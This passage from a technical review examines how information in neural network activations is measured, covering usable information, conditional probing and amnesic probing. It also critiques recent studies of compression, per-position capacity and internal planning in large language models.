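The full learning curve is more informative than any single point on it, but it depends on the prior and the architecture. The probes in Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments also only approximated Bayesian learners, because ordinary training with a weight penalty finds the most probable weights instead of averaging over all of them.

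### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a specified set of predictors can obtain. Call the set V, and let f[t] be the probabilities that predictor f assigns to the concept's values when it receives activation t. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss in the set:

H_V(C|T) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[T](C).

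(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since no single predictor may reach it.) H_V(C) is the lowest average loss without any activation. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(T→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|T).

The set V must allow predictors to ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If a concept has only a few possible values, a probe with an adjustable bias can match the label frequencies, so H_V(C) equals H(C). Usable information is then at most I(C;T) and can be estimated directly from a probe's test loss.

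With continuous concepts, usable information can exceed mutual information. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of adjustable size, usable information is ½ log (1/(1 − R²)) for any concept, including the yes-or-no concept above, for which this was 3.32 bits. If the error size is fixed, usable information also depends on the concept's units. In an example from Xu and colleagues, where the error variance is ½, usable information in nats is R² times the concept's variance, so recording the concept in units ten times smaller would multiply usable information by 100.

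Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message carries as much mutual information about its topic as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could recover the plain text. But an ordinary language model can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption increases the information it can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.

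One can also calculate usable information for a single example by comparing the probability a probe assigns to the correct label with and without the activation. If the activation lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the value is log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits. A negative value means the predictor would have done better without the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026).

Restricting the predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n samples if V is not too complex. In their example, the predictors are linear with limited weights. If the activation and concept vectors have length at most 1, the error with 10,000 samples is at most 0.35 nats with 95 per cent probability. This guarantee is weak because usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in that case, but a million samples reduce the error bound to 0.035 nats. The number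 of neurons is not in the formula, but it matters indirectly because activation vectors usually get longer as neurons are added.

### A concept that no linear probe can find

Suppose two neurons are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is whether their values match (the exclusive-or problem). Together the neurons determine the concept, so they carry 1 bit of information about it, but either neuron alone carries none.

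A linear probe computes a score z = w₁A + w₂B + b and converts it into a probability that the signs agree. Its loss is log₂ (1 + e^−z) if they do and log₂ (1 + e^z) if they don't. The score is b + w₁ + w₂ or b − w₁ − w₂ when the signs agree, and b + w₁ − w₂ or b − w₁ + w₂ when they differ, so it averages b in both cases. Both loss curves are convex, so spreading the scores around b cannot reduce the average loss. The loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero. The probe then always predicts 50 per cent and has a loss of 1 bit, so a linear probe can extract 0 bits.

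Suppose we now add the product AB as a third coordinate. It is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. With a weight of 5 on this coordinate, the loss is 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as the weight grows. A linear probe can now recover the full bit, although the mutual information hasn't changed.

A single layer can compute whether A and B, each 1 or −1, have the same sign. If two ReLU neurons compute max(A + B, 0) and max(−A − B, 0), their outputs add up to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Linearly usable information about whether the signs agree can therefore rise from 0 to 1 bit between layers, which matches the ordinary idea that a network computes its results step by step.

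### Linear maps and weight penalties

Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the usable information for linear probes with unrestricted weights, because multiplying the probe's weights by the inverse matrix undoes the map. The accuracy of the best linear classifier is unchanged for the same reason. Adding a constant vector to the activations makes no difference either, because the probe's bias can compensate for it.

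Invertible nonlinear maps can change the amount of linearly usable information. In the exclusive-or example, replacing the second neuron with the product of the two turns (A, B) into (A, AB). This map is invertible, since multiplying A by AB gives back B, but it raises linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Applying the map again reduces that information to 0.

Most researchers train probes with a penalty on large weights, which breaks the linear invariance. Suppose a neuron is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, each half the time, and the probe's weight cannot exceed 1.

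| Neuron's values | Usable information with a weight of at most 1 |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.07 bits |
| ±1 | 0.55 bits |
| ±10 | 0.9999 bits |

Without the limit, the answer would be 1 bit in every row. A penalty on the sum of squared weights has a similar effect. Rotations don't change this penalty, but it favours directions in which activations vary widely. One can restore the invariance by first transforming the activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction.

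Rescaling the activations can also change the variational code and Bayesian mutual information, because both use a fixed prior over the weights. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for linear predictors requires a limit on the size of the weights, so it too applies to a quantity that depends on scale.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often measure what a layer adds to the words themselves by subtracting a baseline, such as the usable information in word vectors that ignore context. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a concept has four equally likely values. The word vector narrows them to two, and the layer's activation reveals only which of those two is right. Each provides 1 bit alone, so the difference is zero, even though together they provide 2 bits.

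Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B and the activation T, and the other receives B and a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(T→C | B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,T),

which is 1 bit in the example. They applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using layer 0 as the baseline. The results are in bits.

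| Concept | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between layers 1 and 2 halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Layer 2 has lost some of what the word vector provided but kept most of what context adds. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the conditional measurement showed that part-of-speech information not available from layer 0 persists much deeper, whereas ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditioning barely changed the trends for named entities and sentiment.

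In theory, the conditional value cannot be lower than the simple difference, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. The drop from 0.18 to 0.17 bits for sentiment must therefore be an estimation error, and its size gives a rough idea of how precise these figures are.

Hewitt and colleagues also conclude from the theorem about sentences that the goal of probing was never to estimate mutual information. Giving every sentence its own integer preserves all the mutual information, but nobody would consider the integers as useful as BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues had instead taken the theorem as a reason to question whether probing makes sense.

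### Predicting one layer from another

The concept can also be another layer's activations. Almudévar and Ortega predict each of two layers from the other, calculate R² in both directions, and use the lower value as a measure of similarity. They compared layers from 58 image classifiers, first allowing only rotations and reflections, then adding uniform scaling, and finally allowing any linear map with a shift. Allowing more maps raised the score for every pair of layers.

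Scores based on rotations with a uniform change of scale closely tracked CKA, the similarity index that Kornblith and colleagues preferred, with one measure explaining 94 per cent of the variance in the other across pairs of layers. The figure was 65 per cent for an index based on canonical correlations between high-variance directions. These comparisons covered only fully connected networks, and the study didn't include transformers.

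Almudévar and Ortega also relate usable information to stitching, in which a simple map passes one network's activations into the later layers of another. The increase in loss over using the second network's own activations measures the usable information that the first network's activations lack. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. Layers that could reconstruct each other nearly always supported the same task. Many pairs that could not reconstruct each other also did, since a task may need only a small part of what a layer encodes.

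### Is the choice of predictors arbitrary?

Pimentel and Cotterell write that limiting the analysis to linear probes "seems arbitrary", and the choice of probe can reverse which of two layers appears to carry more information about a concept. Suppose one layer contains the two neurons from the exclusive-or example, and another contains a single neuron that matches the concept 90 per cent of the time. A linear probe extracts 0 bits from the first layer and 0.53 from the second. A small nonlinear probe extracts 1 bit from the first and still 0.53 from the second.

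Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition makes the assumption explicit. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of predictors a design freedom. Hewitt and colleagues treat the set of predictors as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a concept, and say researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. One such hypothesis is that distances between linearly transformed word vectors match the distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree. A probe of exactly that form tests the hypothesis, whereas a more powerful probe could succeed even if the hypothesis were false.

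The next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so that step could isolate any concept a linear probe can find, whether or not the network actually uses it. This is a better reason to use linear probes than their simplicity, but it applies only to questions about the next step, because later layers can compute nonlinear functions, including exclusive-or.

The alternatives to usable information also require choosing which functions to allow. Description length requires an architecture and a code, and Bayesian mutual information requires an architecture and a prior. Voita and Titov found that their results were stable across ten probe settings, but all ten were networks with one or two hidden layers, so this doesn't show whether the results would hold for linear probes. Even using mutual information amounts to choosing to allow every function.

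Measuring usable information for several nested sets, such as linear probes, networks with one hidden layer and deeper networks, can reduce the arbitrariness of choosing one. Usable information about a concept with a short list of values cannot fall as the set grows, so a measured drop suggests a problem with training or estimation. If one layer has more usable information than another for every set, their ranking doesn't depend on which of these sets is used.

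The choice of probe matters most for claims that information is absent. If any probe succeeds on enough fresh data, that is evidence that the information is present, but a linear probe's failure rules out only linear extraction. Xu and colleagues showed this by testing methods for removing sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from a network's representations. On three datasets, the methods usually hid the attribute from the kind of predictor they were trained against, but other kinds of neural network could still recover it.

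## What has been measured in large language models?

Recent studies of language models mostly convert activations into discrete codes before counting bits. The number of bits depends on which differences between activations the code preserves, and the studies use quite different codes.

### Compression during training

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models go through the fitting and compression phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported for small networks. They mainly used the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They ran each checkpoint on 10,000 passages of at most 512 tokens from C4, a broad crawl of web text.

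Binning every neuron would take too much memory at this scale, so they used a method called soft quantisation:

1. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
2. Scale each token's activation to length 1 and calculate the cosine of its angle with each reference direction.
3. Turn the cosines into probabilities proportional to exp(cosine/ε), where ε is a fixed temperature.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
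5. Do the same for each group of tokens that share a label, average the entropies of the groups, weighted by how common they are, and subtract this from the overall entropy.
6. Divide by log 100 and average over layers.

The result of step 5 equals the mutual information that the label would have with one reference direction picked at random for each activation, using the probabilities from step 3. Apart from sampling error, it therefore cannot exceed the information that the activation carries about the label, but it can be much lower.

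Suppose there are two equally common tokens, each with a single activation, and two reference directions. If one activation has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, step 5 gives an estimate of 0.53 bits. If the activations move closer together and the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 for one and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. In both cases the exact activation identifies the token, so it carries 1 bit.

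In the simplest version of the experiment, the input label X is the current token and the output label Y is the next one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimated information about the next token rose first, then held steady while the information about the current token fell. This shift came at about the time the model's prediction loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, but the smallest model completed only the fitting phase and then oscillated.

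Conklin and colleagues conclude that training produces a nearly optimal compression of the text for predicting what comes next. They measure optimality by the ratio I(Y;T)/I(X;T), whose maximum they take to be 1. The data-processing inequality guarantees this maximum if X is everything the activation depends on, but here X is only the current token and at most three before it. The ratio can therefore exceed 1. For example, an activation that stores an earlier word the text is about to repeat can carry a lot of information about the next token and none about the current one.

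The ratio also moves towards 1 as the labels get longer, regardless of what the network has learned. Many sequences of three or four tokens occur only once in a sample of about five million tokens. If every X and every Y occurred only once, each group in step 5 would contain a single activation, and I(X;T) and I(Y;T) would be equal even in an untrained network. Conklin and colleagues found ratios closer to 1 with longer labels. They suggest that training favours representations of tokens in context, but some of this increase would probably have appeared anyway. They treat the four-token estimates as unreliable.

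The fall in information about the current token is better evidence, because the text and the labels stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and also with two other datasets, Tulu (responses to prompts) and MMLU (exam questions). Rotating the activations is equivalent to drawing new reference directions, so it should change the result little, and step 2 removes any uniform change of scale.

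However, adding the same vector to every activation can change the estimate a lot. Suppose two activations have length 1 and are perpendicular. If we add a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to both, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.99. Their probabilities become much more alike, although the exact activations are as easy to tell apart as before. Scaling up a few neurons can have the same effect. Training could therefore produce apparent compression by enlarging a component that all activations share. Researchers could check for this by subtracting the mean activation at each checkpoint.

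The estimate can also fall because activations for the same token spread out as they take in more context, even if they still identify the token. The word "forgetting" in Conklin and colleagues' title fits their measurement only if it means that tokens become harder to distinguish at this resolution.

### Does compression predict performance?

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlations.

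| Estimated quantity | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

For the last row, Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 samples from Tulu in which raters had preferred one of two responses to a prompt, with each response labeled as preferred or rejected. They note that the preferred responses in Tulu are often also more relevant or more correct, which may explain why this quantity predicts performance in mathematics and factual knowledge as well as in following instructions. The ratio in the third row had almost no correlation with instruction following (0.07).

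The cosine between two random directions shrinks as dimension grows, so Conklin and colleagues adjust the temperature, ε, to compare models of different widths. For activations with 5,120 coordinates, these cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and ε is about 0.0046. A difference of one standard deviation then multiplies the odds between two reference directions by about 20. This factor is nearly the same in a narrower model, because the standard deviation and ε increase by nearly the same proportion.

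The labels aren't comparable across model families, because different families divide text into tokens differently, so "the current token" is a different variable with a different entropy. Models in the same family also share training data and methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Conklin and colleagues report correlations that control for the number of parameters, but a more convincing test would look for the same correlations within each family.

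The absolute values are small. Among the finished models, the highest estimate for the current token was 0.15, or about 1 bit before division by log 100. This isn't a measure of how much information a model keeps about a token, since the estimate could not exceed 6.64 bits even if every token were perfectly recognisable.

### How much can one position hold?

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how the information in an activation grows with the length of the text before it. They ran 262,144 texts from the Pile, a mixed text collection, through Llama 3.2-1B and recorded activations at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024.

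For each layer and position, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each autoencoder converts an activation's 2,048 coordinates into 8,192 bits, each recording whether a weighted sum of the coordinates is negative. Training penalises the reconstruction error, the entropy of the bits and the covariance between pairs of bits. The estimate is the sum of the entropies of the individual bits.

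As with binning, the joint entropy of the bits is the information they carry about the text. Adding up their individual entropies overestimates this unless all the bits are independent, and penalising covariance doesn't guarantee independence. For example, if two bits are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match, every pair is uncorrelated, but the sum is 3 bits and the joint entropy is only 2.

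A dataset of 262,144 equally likely texts has an entropy of exactly 18 bits, so no code can carry more than 18 bits about which of them the model was given. The estimates from Cho and colleagues are well above 18 bits, though below 700. They can be meaningful only as estimates for the wider population of texts, and only if the bits are nearly independent in that population too.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on artificial vectors with 2,048 coordinates, built from up to 512 independent coin flips. The estimates closely matched the number of flips, but were clearly too high without the penalties on entropy and covariance. With 65,536 samples, counting how often each vector occurred could not have given more than 16 bits. The method could reach 512 bits because it assumes independence. These vectors met that assumption by construction, but language has far more complicated dependencies.

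In Llama, the estimated mutual information rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off after more tokens. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts information beyond it.

The comparison between layers may partly reflect the size of the activations. If activations enter the autoencoder at their original scale, multiplying them by ten multiplies the reconstruction error by ten but leaves the entropy penalty the same, so training favors using more bits. Activations tend to grow with depth in these models, so deeper layers could get higher estimates from scale alone. Rotating the activations should matter much less, because the autoencoder's weights can compensate for it.

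The strength of the penalty also sets the resolution. In a separate test of data compression, Cho and colleagues reduced the penalties by a factor of 100. In layer 14, the compressed data grew from 178 to 270 megabytes, and the cosine between original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.82 to 0.86. In layer 5, with the stronger penalties, the cosine was only 0.68. At that cosine, even the best rescaling of the reconstruction misses more than half of the activation's squared length.

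Cho and colleagues then measured entropy during in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. The prompts asked for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. At the position just before the answer, the entropy was lower when the prompt contained more examples, even though the prompt was longer. They conclude that in-context learning works by removing information irrelevant to the task.

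This result is harder to explain by limited bandwidth, which would produce a plateau rather than a fall. More likely, the examples show that the answer must be one of a few sentiment labels, so activations for different sentences become more alike. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the same kind of clustering explained compression in small networks. Even with this clustering, the exact activation could still distinguish every prompt.

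### Can information saturate if prompts remain recoverable?

Cho and colleagues' conclusion appears to conflict with the injectivity proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. Under that proof's assumptions, the exact information in the last-token state keeps growing as the prompt gets longer, and the model discards nothing.

A simple model shows how both results can be right. Suppose each token is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the state is a single number T that starts at 0. After each token b, the network replaces T with (T + b)/2. In binary, this moves the earlier digits one place to the right and puts b in the first place after the point. The digits of T therefore list the tokens from most recent to oldest, so any two different sequences of the same length produce different numbers.

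Now suppose an analyst records only the first 10 or 20 binary digits. The table shows the information about the sequence in bits.

| Tokens read | Exact state | First 20 digits | First 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The network never discards anything, but older tokens have smaller and smaller effects on the state. At either limited resolution, these effects eventually become too small for the analyst to record, so the information levels off and the state seems to have a window of 10 or 20 tokens. Because the plateau depends on the resolution, it isn't a fixed bandwidth of the network.

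The autoencoder similarly discards differences that affect the reconstruction error too little to justify another bit. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two states as different if any coordinate differed by more than about one part in 100,000, a far finer resolution than that of a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.68 or even 0.86. The number format doesn't explain the plateau either, since 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each could hold 32,768 bits.

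Every text in the dataset could still have a different binary code despite the plateau. If several hundred bits of entropy were spread over many nearly independent bits, all 262,144 codes would almost certainly be different. They would then carry the full 18 bits about which text the model was given, both before and after the estimate levelled off.

Cho and colleagues also measured one position at a time. A later position can use attention to retrieve information from an earlier one, so it doesn't need to hold the whole text. At most, the results suggest a limit on what a single position represents prominently, but they don't show that the layer has lost the rest.

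Repeating the measurement with weaker penalties and more accurate reconstructions could test whether there is a real bandwidth. If the plateau rose or moved to later positions, it would reflect the resolution, as in the simple model. A plateau that did not change even with nearly perfect reconstructions would be much stronger evidence of a limit. An untrained model would also be a useful comparison. Its estimate would probably level off too, because attention with random weights usually spreads over many earlier tokens, so each one has only a small effect.

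### Do activations contain information about later tokens?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to investigate whether a model plans ahead in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continues sentences from an invented grammar. In the other, the prompt lists the connections in a network of numbered nodes, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path has two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one.

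They summarised activations with two vector-quantised autoencoders, which replace each input with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The first converted the activations for the whole prompt, from all layers except the last, into one of 256 codes. The second converted the final-layer activation at each generated token into one of 64 codes. They then calculated the mutual information from how often each pair of codes occurred together.

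This is an extremely coarse summary. For the short path task, it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to 8 bits, and the reconstruction error is 75 per cent as long as the original vector of activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore divide each result by the largest one in the same experiment and compare only the relative sizes.

For the grammar, the prompt's code had the most information about the first generated token's activation, and only about a fifth as much about the activation ten tokens later. A larger model, with over 300 million parameters, showed a similar decline. For the short paths, the code had more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, and for the long paths the information stayed comparatively high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may partly work backwards from the goal.

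Exact mutual information might not show any of these patterns. If a model always generates its most probable token, the prompt determines every later activation. If the model is also injective, its activations for the prompt carry all the information about each later activation, no matter how far ahead. The measured decline shows that later activations are less related to the features prominent enough to affect an 8-bit summary. That relationship may well be closer to what people mean by planning, but the result depends on the autoencoder.

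Some of the differences between positions could also come from how varied the activations are. If the codes at the second node have higher entropy than those at the first, they can have higher mutual information with the prompt without being more closely related to it. Dividing each value by the entropy of the codes at that position would help separate the effect of entropy from that of a closer relation to the prompt.

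Each path problem had two correct paths and at least one decoy that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. When a model had produced one of the correct paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information the prompt code held about the other correct path with how much it held about a decoy. They did this for models trained to predict only the next token and for models trained to predict two tokens ahead.

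| Paths | Training | Information about the other correct path, divided by that about a decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92 per cent |
| Short | Two tokens | 6.29 | 88 per cent |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60 per cent |
| Long | Two tokens | 1.82 | 85 per cent |

The connections of both paths are in the prompt, so the exact activations could carry nearly all the information about either one, and the ratio would then be close to 1. A ratio of 7.60 shows that the correct alternative is much more prominent than the decoy, which seems more interesting than finding that the activations contain information about it. An untrained model would be a good control because it has not learned which paths are correct.

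However, the ratios for short and long paths are not directly comparable. For short paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues converted each whole path into one of 512 codes. For long paths, they calculated the information about each intermediate node separately and averaged the results. The lower ratios for long paths could partly reflect this difference in method, not just weaker information about alternatives.

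Counting pairs of codes also makes mutual information too high when the sample is small. With 256 codes for one variable and 64 for the other, the bias is about

(255 × 63) / (2N ln 2) ≈ 11,600/N bits

for N pairs, or 0.12 bits for 100,000 pairs. The appendix gives this bias a minus sign, so the correction it proposes would double the error instead of removing it. The main results use the uncorrected counts. A bias of similar size in every value would make the decline for the grammar look less steep and pull the ratios in the table towards 1, so the true effects may be somewhat larger than the reported ones.

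Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also experimented with an eight-layer model trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They divided the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and measured how much information each block's code contained about the activation that determines the next token. The most recent block contained the most information, and later layers contained more than earlier ones.

They also conclude that most of the information in the most recent block comes from its last position, but their calculation doesn't support this. Let A be the first 15 positions of the block, B its last position and D the activation that determines the next token. What A adds to B is

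I(A;D|B) = I(A,B;D) − I(B;D).

The printed formula instead subtracts I(A;D), which gives what B adds to A. The result was about 0.3 on the paper's relative scale, much lower than the value for the whole block. Taken at face value, this means the last position adds relatively little to the 15 before it, nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

The method was validated on pairs of variables with known mutual information, with each value represented by real activations from a language model. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly with every codebook size, and larger codebooks brought the relative values closer to the truth. This held even when each value corresponded to 16 activations from unrelated texts. These results support using the method for rankings, though only for variables with 1,024 possible values and a simple relation between them.

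Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that their method avoids a problem with some probes, whose results change when one rescales the target, because invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged. This invariance holds for the exact activations but not for a code that an autoencoder has learned from them. The autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, so stretching one direction before training gives that direction more influence on the code.

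### Finding groups instead of amounts

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) use mutual information to detect groups among interacting AI agents. They estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents' hidden states and treat it as the strength of the pair's connection. They then look for a division into two groups that minimizes the total strength of the connections cut, relative to the total strength of each group's connections.

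The researchers first tested the method on small reinforcement-learning agents, where it recovered the groups they had programmed. In a language model, they treated token positions as agents and wrote prompts describing teams. They report that the method found the teams and tracked changes in membership, and that explicit team labels outweighed conflicting descriptions of who interacted with whom.

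Exact mutual information could not reveal these teams in an injective decoder-only model. The state at a later position determines all the text up to that position, and therefore the state at any earlier one. The mutual information between the states at two positions is then the entropy of the text up to the earlier position, whichever teams the tokens belong to. Any division into teams must come from the limited resolution of the estimates.

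The division into groups is less sensitive to estimation error than the amounts of mutual information are. Multiplying every estimate by the same number doesn't change the division. Suppose there are two equal groups, with 0.3 bits between members of the same group and 0.1 bits between members of different groups. Adding a bias of 0.2 bits to every pair leaves the best division unchanged, but the ratio of the two values falls from 3 to 1.7. An error that affects some pairs more than others could still produce the wrong groups.

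Berg and colleagues caution that shared labels, prompts or inputs can create mutual information without any interaction. This applies to the result about team labels. Two tokens that follow the same label share an input, so their activations may be related even if the model doesn't represent the team as a group.

### Which comparisons are best supported?

The table summarises how the three larger sets of measurements would respond to changes in the activations, and which other checks the researchers made.

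| | Conklin and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the activations | Should change little | Should change little | Should change little |
| Rescaling all activations equally | No effect | Probably changes the estimate | Little effect, because they normalise activations first |
| Another resolution | Same phases with 50 directions | Weaker penalties tested for data compression | Several codebook sizes tested on known values |
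| Other data | Same phases on two more datasets | Different trend for sentiment prompts | Different trends for grammar and paths |
| Untrained network | No comparison | None in the main experiments | No comparison |

Comparisons between training steps of one model have the best support, because the width, tokens and text stay the same and Conklin and colleagues found the same trend at two resolutions and on three datasets. It is still uncertain whether the trend reflects how the model separates tokens or a growing component that all activations share.

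Comparisons between token positions are also fairly well supported if the same encoder processes every position, as it does for the generated tokens in the planning study. Cho and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each position, so differences between autoencoders could affect their curves. However, chance differences in training are unlikely to produce a smooth plateau over several positions.

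Comparisons between layers are weaker because the scale and shape of the activations change with depth, and a method that ignores overall scale can still be sensitive to shape. Comparisons between model families are weaker still because the tokens also differ. None of these studies supports the claim that one model's activations contain a particular number of bits more than another's.

An untrained network with the same architecture would be an easy control for any of these measurements. If both networks are injective on the dataset, any difference in their estimated information about the input must come from how training rearranged the activations or from estimation error.

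## Does information in the activations show that the network uses it?

Activations can carry information that has no effect on what a network does. Suppose a neuron is 1 when a picture shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, but all its outgoing weights are zero. If half the pictures show dogs, the neuron carries 1 bit of information about whether a picture shows a dog, yet changing its value would never change the output. A probe would still find this information, because usable information depends on what the probe can extract, whether or not the network uses it.

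Exact mutual information doesn't show that the network uses a concept either, because in an injective network it is the same at every layer, whether or not the concept affects the output.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several fields think about representation and separates four properties of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether its format suits later processing, and whether later processing uses it. For example, the texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain activity, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Showing that a system uses information requires causal evidence, which neither mutual information nor a probe's accuracy provides.

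### Properties the task doesn't need

The early evidence comes from older models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. A comparison version had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. After training, they used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences, half in each tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

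The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 per cent | 82.8 per cent |
| Subject number | 79.5 per cent | 78.8 per cent |
| Object number | 76.1 per cent | 75.5 per cent |

An accuracy of 82.8 per cent implies that the activations contain at least 0.34 bits of information about tense, even though the network's training gave it no reason to distinguish tenses.

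Much of this information came from the word vectors, which were already trained on other text. When the vectors started out random, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent on the full training data. But even then, holding tense constant made little difference (63.1 per cent, compared with 63.8).

The control isn't perfect. The automatic tense labels agreed with the original ones only 89 per cent of the time, so some sentences in the constant dataset were probably not in the past tense. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about it but did the main task equally well.

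### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted hidden words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

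Without any removal, BERT predicted 57 to 58 per cent of the hidden words. The other percentages are as follows.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
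| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85.5 per cent of the time, yet removing this property lowered BERT's performance by less than one percentage point. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered it far more than removing random directions did. The first row is uninformative because the procedure erased all 768 coordinates of BERT's activations.

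Elazar and colleagues also found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance when BERT could see the word it had to predict. But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the individual cases are better evidence.

The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find. Different sentences will usually still have different activations after 35 of 768 directions are deleted, so the exact mutual information with the property probably doesn't change. Later layers may be able to recover the property from what remains. When the researchers removed the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. A small effect on behaviour can therefore mean either that BERT doesn't use the property or that later layers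 reconstruct it.

A large effect is ambiguous too, because the removed directions may also encode related properties. To check this, the team gave BERT the correct label as an extra input and retrained the last step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, above the original 57. But knowing a hidden word's part of speech makes the word easier to guess, so accuracy could rise even if the removal also damaged other information. Later work, including *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), uses other methods of linear removal.

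### When a probe succeeds and the model fails

Language models sometimes give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from their activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that assign words to two keys, add filler text and then ask for the word assigned to the first key. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's final-layer activations from trials in which the model chose a wrong candidate word after 256 filler tokens. The probe found the correct word 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. If the 50 or so candidates are equally likely in these trials, the activations carry at least 3.35 bits about the correct word.

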